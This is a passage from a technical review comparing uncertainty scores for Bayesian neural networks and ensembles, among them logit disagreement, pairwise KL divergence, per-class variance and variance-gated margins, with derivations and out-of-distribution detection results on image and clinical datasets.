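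Raina tested the score on two networks trained with variational inference, a LeNet-5 on MNIST and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, and drew 500 models from each posterior. The table gives FPR95, which Raina reports as a false-negative rate, in percent.

| Training data | OOD images | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 28.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
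| MNIST | Omniglot | 18.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 15.0 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (letters) | 24.8 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 33.6 | 21.6 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 41.9 | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 43.8 | 37.1 | 34.0 |

Logit disagreement beat mutual information on all eight pairs. It tied with predictive entropy on MNIST, where both missed 11% of images on average, and beat it on CIFAR-10, where it missed 30% and predictive entropy missed 37%. Their AUROCs on CIFAR-10 hardly differ. On CIFAR-100, logit disagreement had a slightly lower AUROC than predictive entropy (0.898 against 0.903), even though its miss rate was six percentage points lower. Its advantage there is mainly that fewer familiar images get extreme scores.

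Raina also tried the entropy of the weights $w_m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits. Both did about as well as $D$, as expected, since all three depend on $v/\bar z^2$ when the spread is small.

The results don't prove that the spread of the logits is responsible, because the ratio also rises when the mean logit falls, as it often does on unfamiliar images. If the variance were the same on every image, $D$ would rank images exactly as their mean logit does, and the largest expected logit had already beaten predictive entropy in Raina and Schmah's experiments. Raina doesn't compare $D$ with the largest expected logit. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations of the last layer's weights were also multiplied by 100 at prediction time to create more variation, so the width of that posterior was partly a manual choice.

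### Expected pairwise divergence

Mutual information compares each model with the averaged prediction. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* compares the models with each other, using the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models drawn independently. Written out for $M$ models, this is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{mk}\log_2 p_{mk}-\bar p_k\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log_2 p_{mk}\right].$$

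Subtracting $\bar p_k\log_2\bar p_k$ from the first term and adding it back to the second splits the sum into two parts. One is mutual information. The other is the reverse mutual information, which is the average divergence from the averaged prediction to each model:

$$\text{pairwise divergence}=\text{mutual information}+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log_2\frac{\bar p_k}{p_{mk}}.$$

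For two models with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same class, the parts are 0.53 and 0.74 bits. The second part grows without limit as any model's probability for a plausible class approaches zero, because it includes the logarithm of that probability.

The bracket in the first formula is a covariance between a class's probability and its log-probability. With two classes, the expression reduces to the covariance between the logit $a$, taken before the softmax, and the probability $p$, taken after it, divided by $\ln 2$ to give bits. For logits of 4 and 12, the measure is 0.05 bits, which is almost six times the mutual information but still small because the two probabilities barely differ.

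The logistic example shows when the lack of a ceiling matters:

| Distance $\delta$ | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 7.79 |

Far from the boundary, pairwise divergence grows in proportion to distance, but only because about 2% of the models predict the other class. Five sampled networks would usually all predict the same class, and their pairwise divergence would then fall to zero with distance, as would their mutual information.

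Flat predictions affect the new measure too. In the earlier example, the models' probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 on the OOD input and 0.95 and 0.6 on the familiar one. Pairwise divergence is 0.06 bits on the OOD input and 0.32 bits on the familiar one, so, like mutual information, it wrongly ranks the familiar input as more uncertain. Adding expected entropy corrects the order, with totals of 1.03 and 0.95 bits, but predictive entropy separated the two inputs by a wider margin.

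*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* compares pairwise divergence with mutual information, using ImageNet as the familiar data. On ImageNet-O, which as noted earlier favours measures of disagreement, pairwise divergence raised the AUROC of dropout networks from 0.682 to 0.720, but that of an ensemble of different pretrained networks only from 0.717 to 0.718. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard to classify, it raised the AUROC of an ensemble of last layers from 0.694 to 0.813 and lowered that of the ensemble of pretrained networks from 0.890 to 0.880.

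Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) reported a less favourable result from a broader test in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They treat all such scores as estimates of one unknown quantity, the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. The predicting model can be a single network, the averaged prediction, or a network drawn at random. The same three options can stand in for the true model, which gives nine measures. Each measure is the sum of the predicting model's entropy and its divergence from the stand-in.

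In this framework, what counts as "aleatoric" or "epistemic" depends on these choices. Suppose a randomly drawn network stands in for the truth. If a randomly drawn network also makes the prediction, the 0.9 and 0.1 ensemble has 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 1.27 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the averaged prediction is used instead, the total is still 1.74 bits, but the aleatoric part is now the predictive entropy, 1.00 bits, and the epistemic part is 0.74 bits.

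Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image datasets and tested each ensemble on four OOD sets. Predictive entropy and the total uncertainty that includes pairwise divergence had the two best average scores over the 16 pairings. Epistemic measures, including pairwise divergence alone, did worse on average and ranked first on only one pairing (TinyImageNet against house numbers). Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that low label noise in these datasets may explain why entropy did so well. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, epistemic measures did better than the others at intermediate severities and about equally well at the highest.

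They also found that many of the scores ranked familiar CIFAR-10 images in much the same order, but that the scores were far less correlated on LSUN scenes. This supports the earlier explanation of why two scores can seem redundant on familiar data but still differ as OOD detectors.

Because pairwise divergence has no upper bound, one disagreeing network in a large ensemble can give a familiar image a high score just because the other networks are very confident. Suppose one network in 100 is evenly split between two classes and the other 99 give the second class a probability of 0.00001. Pairwise divergence is 0.08 bits. If the 99 lower that probability to $10^{-10}$, the divergence doubles to 0.16 bits, while mutual information stays near 0.035.

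### Variance for each class

Variance has a similar appeal, since it adds up correctly in regression. A class label has no natural numerical value, so Sale and colleagues replace it with $K$ indicators, where $Y_k$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Applying the law of total variance to each indicator and summing gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{mk}(1-p_{mk})+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}(p_k).$$

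The terms on the right measure label noise and disagreement between the models. Each can be reported for a single class, so a doctor could see, for example, that the models agree about melanoma but not about lung cancer.

Variance measures that satisfy the law of total variance can still miss accumulated uncertainty, as the two-class case showed. The total variance depends only on the averaged prediction and cannot exceed $1-1/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes. Sale and colleagues state that their variance measures strictly increase under a mean-preserving spread, but this can hold only for the disagreement term, because the total doesn't change. Even the disagreement term can be small. With two classes, it is 0.00016 for logits of 4 and 12.

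In OOD tests with ensembles of five networks, this term performed much like mutual information. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.882 on handwritten digits and 0.959 on Japanese characters, against 0.895 and 0.969 for mutual information. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD images, its AUROC was 0.761, against 0.760 for mutual information. Both measures had almost perfect AUROCs on CIFAR-10.2, which is odd because that dataset contains new photographs of the same ten classes. A difference in how the images were prepared may explain this.

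Variance also stays small for rare classes, even when the models disagree strongly in relative terms. *Not Just How Much, But Where* corrects for this by dividing by twice the mean:

$$C_k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\bar p_k}.$$

The correction follows from a Taylor expansion of entropy around the averaged prediction. The second derivative of $-p_k\ln p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, so a small spread in $p_k$ lowers expected entropy by about $C_k = \mathrm{Var}(p_k)/(2\bar p_k)$. The sum of these reductions over all classes approximates mutual information in nats. When a class is rare, its variance must be close to zero, but $C_k$ can still approach one half.

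The sum is still bounded. Since $C_k\leq(1-\bar p_k)/2$, it can't exceed $(K-1)/2$, which is 4.5 nats for ten classes, compared with 2.3 for mutual information. If every model is certain, with some choosing class 1 and the rest class 2, the sum is exactly 0.5 nats, whether the split is 50–50 or 99–1. Mutual information is only 0.20 nats when 5% of the models choose class 2. The sum therefore responds strongly to a few models that disagree with the rest, which could help with distant inputs but also makes it sensitive to one bad network.

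Toure and Stephens report these AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Familiar data | OOD data | Mutual information | Variance | Sum of $C_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Japanese characters | 0.724 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Adult intensive care | Newborns | 0.802 | 0.778 | 0.815 |

The gains are small, and they almost vanished with an ensemble of five networks on the hospital data (0.753 for the new score, 0.752 for mutual information). Toure and Stephens attribute the gain on clothing to skewed predictions, for which the sum of $C_k$ exceeds mutual information and so approximates it less well. They provide a diagnostic based on the third moment for when the approximation fails, and warn that dividing by $\bar p_k$ inflates the sum when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, the sum was up to 1.89 times the mutual information.

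Per-class scores were more useful for deciding which medical images a person should check. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, Toure and Stephens measured how often the model passed a serious case as safe, combined over all possible shares of images sent for review. Ranking images by the largest $C_k$ among the serious grades gave 0.285 (lower is better), against 0.436 for mutual information and 0.650 for the summed variance of those grades. Restricting the score to one class made OOD detection worse. On FashionMNIST, the best single class, bags, had an AUROC of 0.683.

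Their label-noise experiment suggests that the formula matters less than how the networks are trained. They randomised between 10% and 50% of the training labels and compared the percentage changes in the average scores. In networks trained end to end with a low-rank Gaussian posterior, which restricts how the weights can vary together, the percentage change in mutual information was at most 4% of the change in expected entropy. On FashionMNIST, this ratio averaged about 10% with a full-rank posterior and with dropout. With a low-rank posterior over only the last layer, on top of frozen, pretrained features, it was between 74% and 183%. Replacing mutual information with the sum of $C_k$ made little difference in either case.

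### Variance-gated scores

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, use the spread of the probabilities to discount classes on which the models disagree. Each class gets a weight

$$\Gamma_k=1-\exp\left(-\frac{\bar p_k}{c\,s_k}\right),$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of its probability across the models and $c$ is a sensitivity setting. Multiplying each model's probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to sum to one gives new predictions, from which one can compute the usual entropies.

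The gated total can fall when models disagree, which is the wrong direction for a detector. Two models that give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have a predictive entropy of 0.88 bits, but with $c=1$ the gate lowers it to 0.80 because it discounts the less probable class more heavily. If both models gave 0.7, the total would stay at 0.88 bits. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) acknowledge this effect in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, and they turn the gate into a layer that learns $c$ separately for each class during training.

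Both papers also propose a simpler score, which considers only the two most probable classes:

$$U=1-\bar p_1\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{\bar p_1-\bar p_2}{s_1+s_2}\right)\right].$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two models both give the leading class 0.9, the score is 0.10. If they give it 1.0 and 0.8, the score rises to 0.15, although predictive entropy is the same. The score reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the averaged prediction is split evenly between two classes. It is therefore the same for models that both predict 0.5 and models that are certain of opposite classes, as is predictive entropy.

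The 2026 paper tested this margin score with house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images. For networks with five output layers on a shared body, its AUROC was 0.941, within the run-to-run variation of mutual information. With 100 output layers, it was about 0.92, while pairwise divergence dropped to 0.891. Gillis and colleagues attribute that drop to the unbounded logarithm, which amplifies disagreement about improbable classes. When dropout produced the variation between models, the margin score's AUROC was 0.934, about 0.02 higher than the other measures.

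These comparisons omit both predictive entropy and the largest averaged probability, so they don't show how much the spread contributes. The score also ignores all but two classes, which is a risk in OOD detection. Gillis and colleagues list a shift that appears mainly in the less probable classes as a case where the score is unsuitable. They designed it for deciding whether to trust the leading class or ask a person, and it suits that purpose.

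They also say the margin score takes much less computation than pairwise divergence, whose compute time they say grows with the square of the number of models. With 100 models and 1,000 classes, they measured 176 microseconds per input for pairwise divergence and 0.5 for the margin score. But the 176 microseconds comes from comparing every pair of models separately. The covariance form given above needs only averages over the models, so its compute time grows linearly with the number of models, like that of mutual information.

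Gates can't create disagreement between the models. In the 2025 experiments, the 100 output layers in an ensemble sometimes converged to nearly the same solution after long training. Changing the sensitivity setting then had no effect, which makes the collapse easy to notice.

### Logit variance without sampling

If only the last layer is Bayesian and its weights have a Gaussian posterior, the logit variance has an exact formula. For a two-class model with features $\phi(x)$ and weight covariance $\Sigma$, it is

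$$v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x).$$

The score needs only one pass through the network, so it has no sampling error. The same expression measures disagreement in Bayesian linear regression, where it accumulates in the same way. The 2026 Google paper on analytic uncertainty used it for regression. Zhou and colleagues used it in the MacKay approximation to score pixels, but taking the entropy afterwards caps the score again.

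In classification, however, the covariance depends on how confident the model is on its training data. A Laplace approximation for two classes gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Sigma_p^{-1}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top,$$

where $p_n$ is the fitted probability for training image $n$. In regression, every observation has the same weight. Here, an image classified with 99.9% confidence has a weight of 0.001, while an ambiguous one has a weight of 0.25.

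Clear images therefore constrain the logits very little. Suppose 1,000 clear training images share one feature direction and 100 ambiguous images share a perpendicular one, with unit-length features and a prior variance of 1 in each direction. The logit variance is then 0.50 for a new clear image and 0.04 for a new ambiguous one. Ambiguity no longer causes false alarms, but the clearest familiar images may. The logits of 4 and 12 raised the same problem, but here the posterior itself produces it. Feature collapse remains a separate risk.

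### How the scores compare

All the scores in the table depend on more than the averaged prediction, but they change differently when two models agree on a class and their logits double from 4 and 12 to 8 and 24.

| Score | Depends on more than the average | Upper limit | Effect of doubling the logits | Tests on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit disagreement, as $v/\bar z^2$ | Yes | $M-1$ | None | Beat mutual information; matched or beat predictive entropy on average |
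| Pairwise divergence | Yes | None | Falls | Worse than predictive entropy over 16 pairings |
| Pairwise divergence plus expected entropy | Yes | None | Falls | Among the best two, with predictive entropy |
| Label-wise variance, disagreement term | Yes | $1-1/K$ | Falls | Close to mutual information |
| Sum of $C_k$ | Yes | $(K-1)/2$ nats | Falls | Slightly better than mutual information |
| Variance-gated margin | Yes | 1 | Falls | Similar to or better than mutual information |
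| Analytic logit variance | Yes | None | Quadruples | Higher for users with little data, in regression |

The last column cannot be used to rank the scores, because the tests used different networks and datasets. The OOD tests of label-wise variance, the sum of $C_k$ and the gated margin also compared these scores mainly with mutual information and left out predictive entropy, which is usually the stronger score on image benchmarks.

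A score that keeps the dispersion should have its clearest advantage on familiar images made deliberately ambiguous, as in Dirty-MNIST, but none of these tests used such images. The intensive-care data come closest, since nobody can predict deaths with certainty. On those data, the sum of $C_k$ clearly beat the largest averaged probability, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.688, but mutual information did almost as well, with 0.802.
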